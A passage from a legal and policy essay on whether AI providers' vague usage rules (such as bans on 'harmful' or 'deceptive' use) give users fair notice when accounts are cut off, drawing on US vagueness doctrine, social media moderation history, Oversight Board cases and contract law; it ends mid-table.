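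A rule change can also be unfair if it is applied to past conduct. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, announced that even a single swear word on air could be indecent, then applied this rule to programmes from 2002 and 2003. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the findings because the broadcasters had no fair notice at the time. The Commission hadn't fined Fox and promised not to use the findings against it, but the Court held that this promise was not enough while the Commission still had the power to use them. An AI provider raises the same problem if it applies a new policy to conversations that took place before the policy changed.

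### Private providers and government orders

American courts firmly separate private companies from governments. *Manhattan Community Access v. Halleck* (2019) involved a private non-profit that ran public access television channels in Manhattan. Two producers sued after the non-profit suspended them over a film that criticised it. The city had chosen the non-profit to run the channels, and the state regulated it closely. The Supreme Court still held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment didn't bind the non-profit, because hosting other people's speech is not something that only governments have traditionally done.

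In 2020, a federal appeals court reached the same result in *Prager University v. Google*, after YouTube restricted some videos from a conservative media group. The group argued that YouTube had become a public forum, but the court held that a private company doesn't become part of the government by opening a popular platform to the public. Both cases were about free speech, but due process also binds only the government. Contract and consumer law are therefore the main limits on a private AI provider's discretion.

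The answer may change if a government is behind the cutoff. In *Halleck* the Court recognised that a private body can count as the government when the state compels it to take a particular action or acts jointly with it. If a law required providers to close the account of anyone who used AI for "harmful" purposes, a user could challenge that law as vague, however clear the provider's own policy was. OpenAI's terms allow a cutoff when the law requires one, so a user who loses access for this reason has reason to ask which law OpenAI means.

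Informal pressure is harder to challenge. In 2024, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But officials are still allowed to try to persuade a company, and a user may never learn that they contacted it.

According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government wanted fewer restrictions in that case, but an agency could also press a supplier to close particular accounts.

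If an administrator at a state university suspends a student from the university's ChatGPT workspace, the student can raise a due process claim because a public body made the decision. The student would still have to show that the Constitution protects access to the account.

### Whether private policies should meet the same tests

The case for borrowing the tests is that a cutoff can do more harm than many of the penalties courts have examined. A company whose product runs on one model may lose its income overnight, while Grayned's penalty was $25. The customer may have few alternatives, since few companies sell the most capable models. Moving to a competitor may not help much, because OpenAI and SpaceXSI can both act on use that "could cause risk or harm". The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, already applies a similar test of clarity to private rules.

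Several differences weigh against this. People agree to Anthropic's consumer terms by accessing the service, whereas the criminal law binds them whether or not they agree to it. A user who dislikes the terms can often choose another supplier or download an open model. Providers also have rights, including some freedom to choose their customers, and they can't send anyone to prison. The doctrine is also partly meant to stop legislatures from leaving basic decisions to the police. A company has no such division of powers to protect, because the same management is responsible for writing and enforcing its policy.

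Consent is a weaker objection than it seems, because someone who accepts a ban on "harmful" use agrees to the word without learning which activities it rules out. Having other suppliers matters more for a casual user, who can switch in minutes, than for a company that has spent a year building on one model. The lack of a criminal penalty is a reason for a less strict test, since courts already adjust the tests to the penalty.

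The provider's own rights are the best reason against making the tests binding, but those rights don't prevent a provider from using the tests voluntarily or a user from relying on them in an appeal. One sensible approach is to require clearer wording as the consequences grow. Loose wording may be enough for a warning, but a provider should be able to point to a more definite rule before it closes an account that someone depends on.

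### "Harmful" standing alone

Asking a model how to poison a relative without being caught is clearly harmful use, and asking it to convert a recipe to metric units clearly is not. Reviewers may disagree about whether a risk to oneself counts as harm, for example when an experienced climber asks for help planning a solo climb without ropes. The climb could easily kill him, but it is legal and he has chosen the risk.

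The word "harmful" gives users some notice, because everyone recognises the worst cases. But users can't tell from it whether lost money or hurt feelings count, how much harm is enough, or how closely the use must contribute to the harm. In *Grayned*, the Court could compare a disturbance with an ordinary school day. People use AI for almost everything, so there is no comparable setting for judging whether a use is "harmful".

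"Harmful" does even worse on arbitrary enforcement. Two reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the climber without either misapplying the rule, so a supervisor couldn't use the text to correct one of them. On its own, the word is too vague to justify closing an account except in obvious cases.

Vagueness can also appear inside a more specific rule. Anthropic forbids users from intentionally bypassing its safeguards, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, and prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads. These examples make the methods clear but don't explain which outputs are harmful.

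Adding "with intent to harm" would protect the climber, who wants to survive. It wouldn't settle what harm is, since an activist organising a boycott intends a company to lose money. It would also exempt a careless user who has a model write dosage instructions for a patient leaflet and never checks them. A list of examples such as threats, poisoning and fraud would be more useful, because readers could compare a new case with it. The boycott doesn't resemble any of them. But a list that begins with "including" would still let the provider go beyond it.

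### "Deceptive or misleading information"

Anthropic bans deceptive or misleading information about people, groups, events, laws and procedures, among other subjects. A fake recall notice claiming that a competitor's baby milk is contaminated clearly violates this ban. An accurate summary of a new parking rule, including its exceptions, clearly does not. A harder case is a campaigner's claim that complaints about a water company doubled in a year. The claim is true, but complaints rose only from four to eight, and the company has two million customers.

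The phrase gives better notice than "harmful" because people can compare a statement with the facts. This comparison works well for the recall notice and less well for the water company, where the figures are correct and the dispute is about the impression they leave. Like the ban on false health information, the phrase doesn't mention intent, so it is unclear whether an honest mistake breaks the rule.

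Breadth is a separate problem from vagueness. Someone who asks Claude to write a message luring a friend to a surprise party is creating misleading information about an event. The wording plainly applies, but presumably nobody at Anthropic would want to enforce it. Users therefore have to rely on the company's restraint, much as Fox had to rely on the Commission's promise.

Enforcement could also be arbitrary, especially in politics. A reviewer who likes the water company may see a misleading statistic where another sees normal campaigning. American courts would apply a strict test to a law with this wording because it regulates speech. Anthropic's exception for clearly labelled parody, satire and fiction doesn't help the campaigner, and it appears only in the item about impersonation.

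An intent requirement would help more here than it does for "harmful", because users often tell the model what they want and reviewers can see it. If the campaigner wrote "make this sound much worse than it is", that would be good evidence of intent to deceive. If she asked for a short summary and the model left out the number of customers, it would be hard to blame her. But the person planning the surprise party also intends to deceive, so Anthropic would have to add a condition about consequences, such as that others are likely to be harmed by relying on the information. Examples of misleading statistics would help reviewers treat similar campaigns alike.

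### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

Anthropic announced its ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" on 8 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* quotes the company as saying the ban is "meant to apply only in extreme cases", where users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". The ban does not apply to common forms of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond when CBS asked what counts as "abusive" or "cruel".

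Anthropic said that Claude's ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, on Claude.ai and Claude Code, would "remain the primary enforcement mechanism", which is much milder than cutting off access. Anthropic introduced this ability for two models in August 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026), the model may end a conversation only when the user asks or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. The user can then start another chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic says Claude should not end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

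Anthropic could go further and suspend or terminate an account for suspected cruelty to a model, because the general enforcement clause in its usage policy covers every prohibition. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observes that the wording doesn't explicitly mention banning users for this conduct, and TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* reports that it isn't known whether Anthropic will do so. The policy also applies to developers who use the API. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention an ability to end their conversations, so measures against the account may be the main ones they face.

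The prohibition clearly covers a user who opens new conversations every evening for a month only to threaten Claude with invented tortures. A programmer who swears at Claude after it deletes his work is clearly outside it. Reviewers could disagree about a man who insults Claude for an hour every night to calm down after a stressful job. His behaviour is sustained and abusive, but it has a purpose, so whether the prohibition covers him depends on whether a reviewer accepts stress relief as a good enough reason.

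The words "sustained" and "needless" make the rule clearer than a bare ban on cruelty. A single outburst isn't sustained, and anyone doing real work has a reason for what they write, so it isn't needless. "Cruel" is harder to apply because people usually judge cruelty by the suffering it causes. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes Anthropic as saying in August 2025 that it was "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, rejects the idea of model welfare. A reviewer who can't check whether the model suffered has to judge the conversation by its tone, its length and the user's apparent reasons.

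The rule therefore gives reasonable notice of the extreme cases but leaves much of its enforcement to personal judgement. That discretion matters little when the penalty is one closed conversation, which the user can replace in seconds, but it would matter much more if Anthropic used the same wording to close an account.

An intent requirement could make this rule useless. If Anthropic banned only behaviour meant to make a model suffer, a user who believed that models cannot suffer would never break the rule, however abusive he was. A ban on abuse "for its own sake" would avoid this problem and probably protect the man with the stressful job.

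Examples would help more. Anthropic could describe a few extreme cases and add to the policy the exclusions for frustration, creative work and research, which now appear in the company's explanation but not in the text of the ban. An American court could consider an agency's explanation when interpreting a law, but after *Fox* it would be wary of an assurance that left the agency free to act otherwise. A novelist who writes long scenes of cruelty with Claude has the same reason to want the exclusions in the policy.

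## What social media moderation shows about vague rules

Social media companies also started with rules as loose as a ban on "harmful" use. They made these rules more precise without a court order, mainly because moderators couldn't apply the loose versions consistently. Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, reconstructed this history from internal documents and interviews with people who had run moderation at Facebook and YouTube.

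### From gut feeling to a rulebook

Until late 2008, most of a Facebook moderator's training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down." Moderators also had a list, about a page long, of things to delete. Dave Willner, who later wrote the list's replacement, remembered entries "like Hitler and naked people". Nobody had written down why those entries were there, so the list was little help with anything it left out.

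YouTube had a similar page in mid-2006, when a team of ten handled violations of its terms. In 2007 the company took down an untitled video of a brutal beating, then learned that the victim was an Egyptian protester and that the video documented a human rights abuse. YouTube restored it and wrote an exception to its rule against violence. The company added many more exceptions over the next few years, and a booklet of detailed rules largely replaced the original standards.

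Klonick attributes the change at both companies to rapid growth, a more international public and the hiring of reviewers from many backgrounds. Between May 2009 and May 2011, uploads to YouTube rose from 20 to 48 hours of video a minute. Facebook's early moderators were mostly college students in California, much like its main users, so their gut feelings probably matched what those users would tolerate. A match became less likely after Facebook began outsourcing moderation in 2009 and later set up a team in Hyderabad. Willner told Klonick that forty students asked to delete "all racist speech" would not agree on what was racist.

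The replacement he drafted in 2009 was about 15,000 words long and avoided terms that depended on a moderator's values or feelings. He compared the work to technical writing. Moderators can reliably delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of "ugly clothes".

To identify credible threats, Facebook's moderators looked for a time, a place, a method and a target, and removed any post that specified at least three. Reviewers in Dublin and Hyderabad could count the factors and reach the same answer. But this test would leave up "I'm going to kill you tonight", which gives only a time and a target. It would also remove a boy's promise to hit his brother with a snowball outside school at noon, because that post includes all four factors.

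Bullying was harder to reduce to a checklist. It usually involves unequal power and a history between two people, and a moderator looking at one post can't see either. Facebook settled on removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they disliked it. Jud Hoffman, who worked on the rules with Willner, was sure that people used this rule to get harmless posts removed, and he never found out how often the company decided correctly.

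Facebook first wrote detailed rules for its moderators, then drew on them for the public version, the Community Standards. An AI provider could likewise give its reviewers eighty pages of guidance and publish only the word "harmful". It might then treat similar accounts alike, which would address the worry about arbitrary enforcement, but its users would still have no fair notice of the rules.

### How the Oversight Board tests a rule for clarity

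Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual cases. It must reply to the Board's recommendations but can reject them. The Board judges Meta's rules partly by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The treaty binds states, but Meta has voluntarily committed to respecting human rights under United Nations principles for business.

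Article 19 permits a restriction on expression only if it passes three tests. The rule must be clear and accessible, which lawyers call the legality requirement. The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim, such as public order or the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

The legality requirement combines the two American tests for vagueness, which are fair notice and guidance for those who enforce the rule. It also requires rules to be accessible, so a company can fail it by scattering clear rules across several web pages. The Board applies the requirement to penalties too, so it may rule against a company's penalty even when the company has shown a clear violation.

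### An undefined rule: the COVID cure case

In October 2020 a user posted a video and text in French in a Facebook group with more than 500,000 members. The user described hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin as a cure for COVID-19 and accused the French medicines agency of a scandal for refusing to authorise it. Facebook removed the post under a rule against misinformation that contributes to the risk of "imminent violence or physical harm". The company argued that people who believed in a cure might ignore health advice or medicate themselves.

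In January 2021, the Oversight Board's *Claimed COVID cure* decision required Facebook to restore a post. The Board first applied Facebook's own rule and found that Facebook had not shown how the post created an imminent risk. Facebook had relied on general expert advice that false cures are dangerous, but the user was criticising a government policy, and people in France couldn't get the drugs without a prescription.

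The Oversight Board then found the rule itself too vague. Facebook had not defined "misinformation", and it had told users that moderators needed more context to enforce the rule without saying what kind. It had also announced changes in its online newsroom without adding them to the Community Standards, and the versions didn't match. One covered posts that "could contribute" to imminent harm, while another covered only posts that did contribute. On proportionality, the Board found that Facebook had not explained why a milder measure, such as adding context to the post, wouldn't have been enough.

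Meta committed to act on six of the seven recommendations, according to *Case on Hydroxychloroquine, Azithromycin and COVID‑19*, its page tracking the response. It gathered its rules on health misinformation into one help article, with examples of claims it would remove and answers about satire and personal anecdotes. Under the policy that resulted from the case, according to a later Oversight Board opinion, Meta removed about 80 distinct claims about COVID-19 and relied on public health authorities to decide whether a claim was false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

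Meta had therefore replaced an undefined word with a list and a specified type of outside expert. Users could look up a claim before posting it. But someone has to keep such a list up to date, and Meta depended on the authorities to be right and reasonably quick.

The clearer policy didn't settle the original disagreement. Meta took no further action on the recommendation to use milder measures when harm is possible but not imminent. It accepted the principle but still thought this post met the threshold for imminent harm, since people outside France could read it and medicines cross borders. Two careful bodies applied the word "imminent" to the same facts and reached opposite conclusions. OpenAI's "could cause risk or harm" ground, which doesn't require imminence, leaves more room for this kind of dispute.

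### A penalty without a standard: the Trump case

On 6 January 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, President Donald Trump posted a video that told them to go home but added "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it 80 minutes later. He then posted a statement calling them "great patriots". Facebook removed that within eight minutes and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely" and for at least the two weeks until the transfer of power. It later asked the Oversight Board to review the decision.

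In *Former President Trump's suspension*, published in May 2021, the Oversight Board agreed that Facebook had been right to restrict Trump's accounts. Both of his posts about the Capitol riot broke the rule against praising people involved in violent events. The Board criticised that rule as unclear, as it had in an earlier case, but the riot was so plainly the kind of event the rule covered that its vagueness didn't matter. American courts reason similarly when a law clearly applies to the person challenging it.

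The Oversight Board did, however, object to the indefinite length of the suspension. Facebook's usual penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. Its Community Standards didn't mention indefinite suspensions, and Facebook didn't explain what would trigger one or when it would lift one. It also gave the Board no earlier example. The Board called the penalty "standardless" and gave the company six months to choose a proper one.

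Trump's representatives argued that Facebook had no rule about protecting a peaceful transfer of power until after the events. Facebook wanted to keep "operational flexibility", including the option of a permanent ban, because the situation was unprecedented. The Oversight Board accepted that a company needs some discretion to suspend accounts in an emergency, but objected to leaving users uncertain indefinitely.

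Instagram's terms already had a catch-all clause that let the company cut off anyone who created "risk or legal exposure" for it. The Oversight Board quoted this clause among the relevant rules but based its decision on the specific ban on praising violence. Facebook could therefore act within hours against conduct it called unprecedented without relying on the catch-all.

Responding for Facebook on the day of the decision, Clegg (2021), in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, welcomed the finding that the suspension was justified and noted that the Board had not said how long it should last. The Board had refused to set a length because choosing a penalty was Facebook's job. Facebook eventually settled on two years, according to *Social Media and the Appearance of Corruption*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A two-year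 suspension can be harsher than an open-ended one that ends up lasting a month, but the user knows the penalty and can argue that it is too long.

The Oversight Board also recommended that Facebook write a policy for crises and new situations that its normal procedures couldn't handle, with limits on what Facebook could do and a deadline for reviewing its decision. Before an influential user's suspension ended, the Board said, Facebook should check whether the danger had passed and, if necessary, suspend the user for another fixed period. An AI provider could write similar limits into its own emergency power, so that suspended customers wouldn't face the open-ended wait that OpenAI's standard business agreement allows.

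### Notice, numbers and appeal

The Santa Clara Principles cover what a company owes its users after it makes a moderation decision. Human rights groups and academics published them in 2018 and issued a longer second version after a consultation in 2020 and 2021. The principles are voluntary, but the EU's Digital Services Act makes some similar duties legally binding.

A company that follows the Santa Clara Principles tells each affected user the clause they broke, the content that broke it, how the company detected the violation, and whether a government was involved. The notice must remain available after the account closes. For an appeal, the user gets a deadline, a chance to add information, and a decision with reasons from people who took no part in the original decision. None of the four AI providers compared earlier promises to give consumers a reason for a cutoff.

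Companies should also publish how many accounts they suspend under each category of rule and how many appeals succeed. These figures could help reveal vague rules. If users won 40% of appeals against cutoffs for "deception" but 3% of appeals against cutoffs for malware, the provider would have good reason to review how it words and applies its ban on deception. A low success rate is harder to interpret because it can mean either that the original decisions were right or that the appeal is a formality.

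Twelve large companies endorsed the 2018 version of these demands, but the Santa Clara Principles consultation report found that only Reddit had fully implemented it. Participants in the consultation also complained that platforms still relied on terms such as "offensive", well over a decade after YouTube wrote its first booklet.

### How consistently moderators apply the rules

Willner's remark about forty students is an experienced moderator's impression rather than a measurement, but the Trump case provides some figures. Facebook told the Oversight Board that it had confirmed five violations on Trump's Facebook page before January 2021. Reviewers or automated systems had at first marked 20 other items on his accounts as violations, but the company later decided they were not. First judgements on these accounts were therefore often wrong by Facebook's own later standard. The same ratio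 might not hold for other users, because Trump was an exceptional case and Facebook gave some high-profile accounts an extra review that most people didn't get.

A provider can test its wording by having two reviewers separately judge the same accounts. Their rate of agreement can be misleadingly high because most accounts are innocent. Suppose each reviewer would close 50 of 1,000 accounts, but they agree on only 25 of these. They also agree to leave 925 accounts open, so they agree on 95% of all the accounts. Yet half of the users one reviewer would cut off would keep their access under the other.

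Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each closed 5% of accounts at random would agree 90.5% of the time. If they actually agreed 95% of the time, their kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Claims that moderators or models "agree 95% of the time" therefore mean little without the share of accounts that broke a rule.

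A language model that applies one written policy to every account may be more consistent than a team of human reviewers, but its decisions can still be wrong. If it misreads a clause, it can repeat the mistake in thousands of cases, and an appeal to the same model may fail for the same reason.

### Wrongful bans at Meta in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a *New York Times* investigation to describe the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

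Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a human review appeals.

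Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are evidence of poor appeals at Meta, but not of a fault in the new tools. The petition doesn't measure errors, since people can sign it without having lost an account, and those who were wrongly banned may never hear of it.

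The 13% figure comes from Meta and compares the new tools' mistakes with those of staff, so it doesn't show how often either is wrong. If staff made 1,000 mistakes in a batch of cases, the new tools would make 870 in the same batch. Counting mistakes also requires knowing the right answer, which is fairly easy when the case is a stolen account. Under a rule against "deception", two trained people may disagree without either being clearly wrong, so Meta's error rate depends on whose answer it counts as correct.

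Rodney's case shows a limit of clear drafting. The ban on child exploitation material is one of the clearest prohibitions, and Meta misapplied it because it had the wrong facts about who controlled the account. A more precise rule wouldn't have helped her, but a person who could read her documents and reverse the decision probably would have.

### How far the comparison with AI accounts holds

Facebook posts are often visible to many people, who can see what the company tolerates, complain about what it removes and compare cases. Conversations with an AI model are mostly private, so users can't learn the limits by watching each other. Published examples therefore matter more for AI than for social media, although a provider would usually have to invent them or remove personal details. A notice also needs to identify the conversation it concerns, because the user may have had hundreds and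 nobody else saw it.

Privacy also changes the assessment of harm. The Oversight Board gave weight to Trump's audience of at least 35 million on Facebook, whereas a chatbot's answer may have one reader. This weakens the case for cutting someone off over a false statement that they never publish. The free expression interest remains, since Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information, and many people use chatbots to seek it.

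The comparison with speech is weaker when someone uses AI to prepare for a crime. A burglar who asks a model about a family's alarm system and then about their holiday dates isn't trying to tell the public anything, so arguments based on public debate have little force. But the argument for clear rules doesn't depend on public debate. American courts, for example, have applied the vagueness doctrine to laws on loitering and wages as well as speech.

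Facebook's way of writing rules is harder to apply to AI use, because a reviewer can see an orange hat in a photo, but a house-sitter could ask the same questions as a burglar. A provider can still list observable warning signs, as Facebook did for threats, and ask reviewers to look for several at once. But the list will flag some house-sitters, so a reviewer needs to hear the user's explanation before making the cutoff permanent.

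Giving notice is not always safe, and even the Santa Clara Principles let a company withhold it in cases such as spam, phishing and malware, if its rules list the exceptions. An AI provider could likewise suspend a suspected attacker at once and withhold details of how it detected the attack, while still telling ordinary customers which rule they broke.

Businesses may depend more on an AI service than on a social media account. The Hansons lost contact with customers, but a company that has built its product on one model may lose the product itself. A fixed end date or a clear condition for restoring access is therefore even more valuable to such a company than it was to Trump, and an appeal that takes weeks may come too late.

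AI providers also have less need for rigid rules with large business customers than Facebook and YouTube had with their users. Those platforms moved towards rigid rules because they had to judge an enormous number of posts from strangers, with little time for each. An AI provider has far fewer business accounts than consumer ones, often knows who runs them, and can ask what a suspicious pattern means before it acts. It could keep a fairly open standard for these customers and explain its reasoning case by case. That would be much harder to do consistently for millions of consumer accounts, so detailed rules and published examples matter more there.

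## Checking whether the clause would hold in law

If an AI user's appeal to the provider fails, they have to turn to contract, consumer or platform law. How much these laws help depends mostly on where the user lives and whether they use the service for work. A clause that a California court would enforce may be invalid in Germany.

### Why a provider needs no court

A provider can end access by changing a setting on its own systems, without proving a violation to anyone. If the user does nothing, the cutoff stands, even if the clause behind it was invalid. The user therefore has to start any legal case and pay for it.

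Providers would have a harder time if they had to sue. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that no model developer had yet gone to court for money or an injunction against someone who broke its terms. The only enforcement they found was some account suspensions. They doubt that such lawsuits would succeed, for several reasons:

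- Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's outputs or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a developer may have nothing to license.
- Some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free.
- A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user posts a model's answers on a public forum, a rival company that never had an account can train on them.
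- Competition law may defeat a ban on building rival products.

Arguing that a clause is unenforceable gives a customer little protection against a cutoff. A court might refuse to enforce OpenAI's ban on training competing models with its outputs, but OpenAI could still stop serving a customer who broke it. Being free to use the outputs it already has wouldn't entitle the customer to more.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislation separate good uses of AI from bad ones, because private terms can discourage honest research and competition. They accept that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse. They also describe California's AI Transparency Act, which relies on private licences. It requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A licensee can tell in advance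 what will trigger that cutoff, unlike with a ban on "harmful" use.

### Whether good faith limits the provider's discretion

In the United States, a user's simplest claim is that the provider broke an express promise. For example, if Anthropic ended a business customer's contract without the promised 30 days' notice, the customer could sue without arguing about the usage policy.

A user with no express promise to enforce can invoke the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. American courts read this duty into every contract to stop one side from depriving the other of the benefits of the deal. OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe specify California law, under which two cases set the limits of the duty.

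In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), an office tenant asked its landlord for permission to sublet. The landlord instead ended the lease, which allowed it to do so and to keep any profit from reletting the space. The California Supreme Court sided with the landlord because the implied duty of good faith can't forbid what a contract expressly permits. But the court added that a party with a discretionary power over someone else's rights must use it in good faith, and that objectively unreasonable conduct can breach this duty even without a bad motive.

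*Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995) concerned early recordings by the singer Tom Waits. Third Story Music had sold Warner the right to market them or, "at its election", not to. Third Story wanted a new release, but Warner refused to allow it without Waits's consent, which he withheld. A California appeal court held that good faith didn't limit Warner's choice. The court would add such a limit to an express discretion only if the contract would otherwise contain no real promise, and this contract did contain one because Warner had guaranteed Third Story a minimum payment.

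The exact wording of a cutoff clause therefore matters. Under these cases, SpaceXSI's right to end access for "no reason" would leave users little room to argue bad faith. OpenAI has to "determine" that one of its grounds applies, so a user could argue that it never honestly did so and, for example, closed the account over public criticism of the company. The user would struggle to prove this without OpenAI's internal records, and "could cause risk or harm" is so broad that OpenAI could usually name some risk.

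Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which cover teachers and schools, allow the company to end access "at its sole discretion if we believe there is misuse". A teacher could argue that "if we believe" requires a genuine belief. Anthropic could reply that it alone decides what counts as misuse, but a judge could still ask whether anyone at the company actually believed there was misuse.

### Whether the promise is illusory or the term unconscionable

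A promise is illusory if the person who makes it remains free not to perform. Suppose a customer pays $240 for a year of access, and the contract lets the provider end the service the next day, for no reason, and keep the money. The provider's promise of access is arguably illusory.

A court could then decide that no contract exists. The customer might get the money back but couldn't enforce any right to access. Or the court could apply the exception in *Third Story* and require the provider to act in good faith, which would make its promise a real one. Both arguments are weaker if the provider owes the customer a notice period or a refund, as Anthropic sometimes does.

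A user can also argue that a clause is unconscionable. California courts look for unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in its terms, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Consumers can usually show some unfairness in how the contract was made, because they have to accept the terms as they are or go without the service, but it is harder to show that the clause itself is too one-sided.

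In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeal court upheld the dismissal of a case against Twitter, whose terms allowed it to suspend accounts "for any or no reason". Twitter had permanently suspended Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer, in November 2018 over posts about transgender women that it judged to be hateful conduct. She argued that Twitter had changed its policy without the notice it had promised, then applied the new version to her older posts. The court also rejected her argument that the terms were unconscionable, partly because a company that offers its service for free may have good reason to limit its obligations.

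That reasoning fits a free ChatGPT account better than a paid one. A business that pays thousands of dollars a month might still lose, since companies often agree to contracts that either side can end. The business would have a better argument if the provider could cut it off immediately, without giving a reason or a refund.

### Whether Section 230 protects the provider

Murphy also lost because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Under subsection (c)(1), a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The court saw Twitter's removal of posts and accounts as a publisher's decision about other people's content, so Section 230 blocked even her contract claim.

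A federal appeals court was more willing to let contract claims proceed in *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024). Users who had lost money to scam advertisements on Facebook sued Meta for breaking a promise in its terms to fight such advertisements. The court allowed the contract claims because Meta's duty came from that promise, not from its role as a publisher. An AI user who can point to a specific promise about notice or termination therefore has a better chance than one who only objects to the provider's judgement.

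Subsection (c)(1) may well not apply to an AI service at all. It doesn't protect information that the provider helped to create, and a model's answers are at least partly the provider's own work. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection, though his remark was not a ruling.

A provider could answer that it closed the account because of prompts the user wrote. But the provider doesn't publish questions that people ask a chatbot in private. The comparison with Twitter is stronger if OpenAI removes a custom GPT that its builder had offered to the public.

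Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A cutoff takes away a general tool as well as objectionable material, so it may go further than this subsection allows. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court also held that "otherwise objectionable" doesn't cover software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. OpenAI could therefore have trouble relying on the subsection against a customer it cut off for training a rival model.

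Even if neither subsection applies, the user still has to show that the provider broke the contract or some other law.

### Whether a claim is worth bringing

Outside Europe, users of OpenAI's consumer services agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge. They can opt out within 30 days of creating an account. Everyone else must try to settle the dispute informally for up to 60 days before starting arbitration. The terms also ban class actions, and the US Supreme Court has enforced similar bans since 2011. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50.

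Arbitration has some advantages for the user. The hearing normally takes place by video, and OpenAI won't ask for its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. A user can also sue in small claims court, where Californians have been able to claim up to $12,500 since 2024.

The cap on damages is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. It also excludes liability for lost profits, goodwill and data. Suppose an illustrator in Ohio has paid $20 a month for a year when OpenAI closes her account without good reason, and she misses a $5,000 commission as a result. OpenAI's terms exclude the lost commission and cap her other damages at $240.

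The cap would probably survive in California. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach. A mistaken cutoff would usually be an ordinary breach. The cap doesn't prevent the illustrator from asking for her account back, but she may have moved to another service long before an arbitrator decides.

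People who want someone else's account closed face different obstacles. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco asked the court to stop the company from giving her ex-boyfriend access to any of its products and to make it check that he hadn't opened new accounts (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, she feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, and to give her lawyers his chat logs.

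OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, a day before the stalking victim sued. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that the company agreed to the block but rejected her other requests. Because OpenAI agreed to the block, the temporary order settled little about what rights a user has in an account. But OpenAI's terms allow it to cut off access when the law requires it, so the order gave the company a clear ground for keeping this account closed.

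The case also shows why a provider may prefer to cut off too many users rather than too few. The woman sought punitive damages for negligence, among other claims. The liability cap is part of OpenAI's contract with its users, so it wouldn't normally protect the company from a victim suing over someone else's account. A wrongly suspended subscriber, by contrast, may be able to claim only a few hundred dollars.

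### OpenAI's terms inside and outside Europe

Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have much better terms. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* have the same "risk or harm" ground for cutting off access as its terms for other countries, but differ in how OpenAI must decide and what a user can do afterwards.

| | Europe and the UK | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
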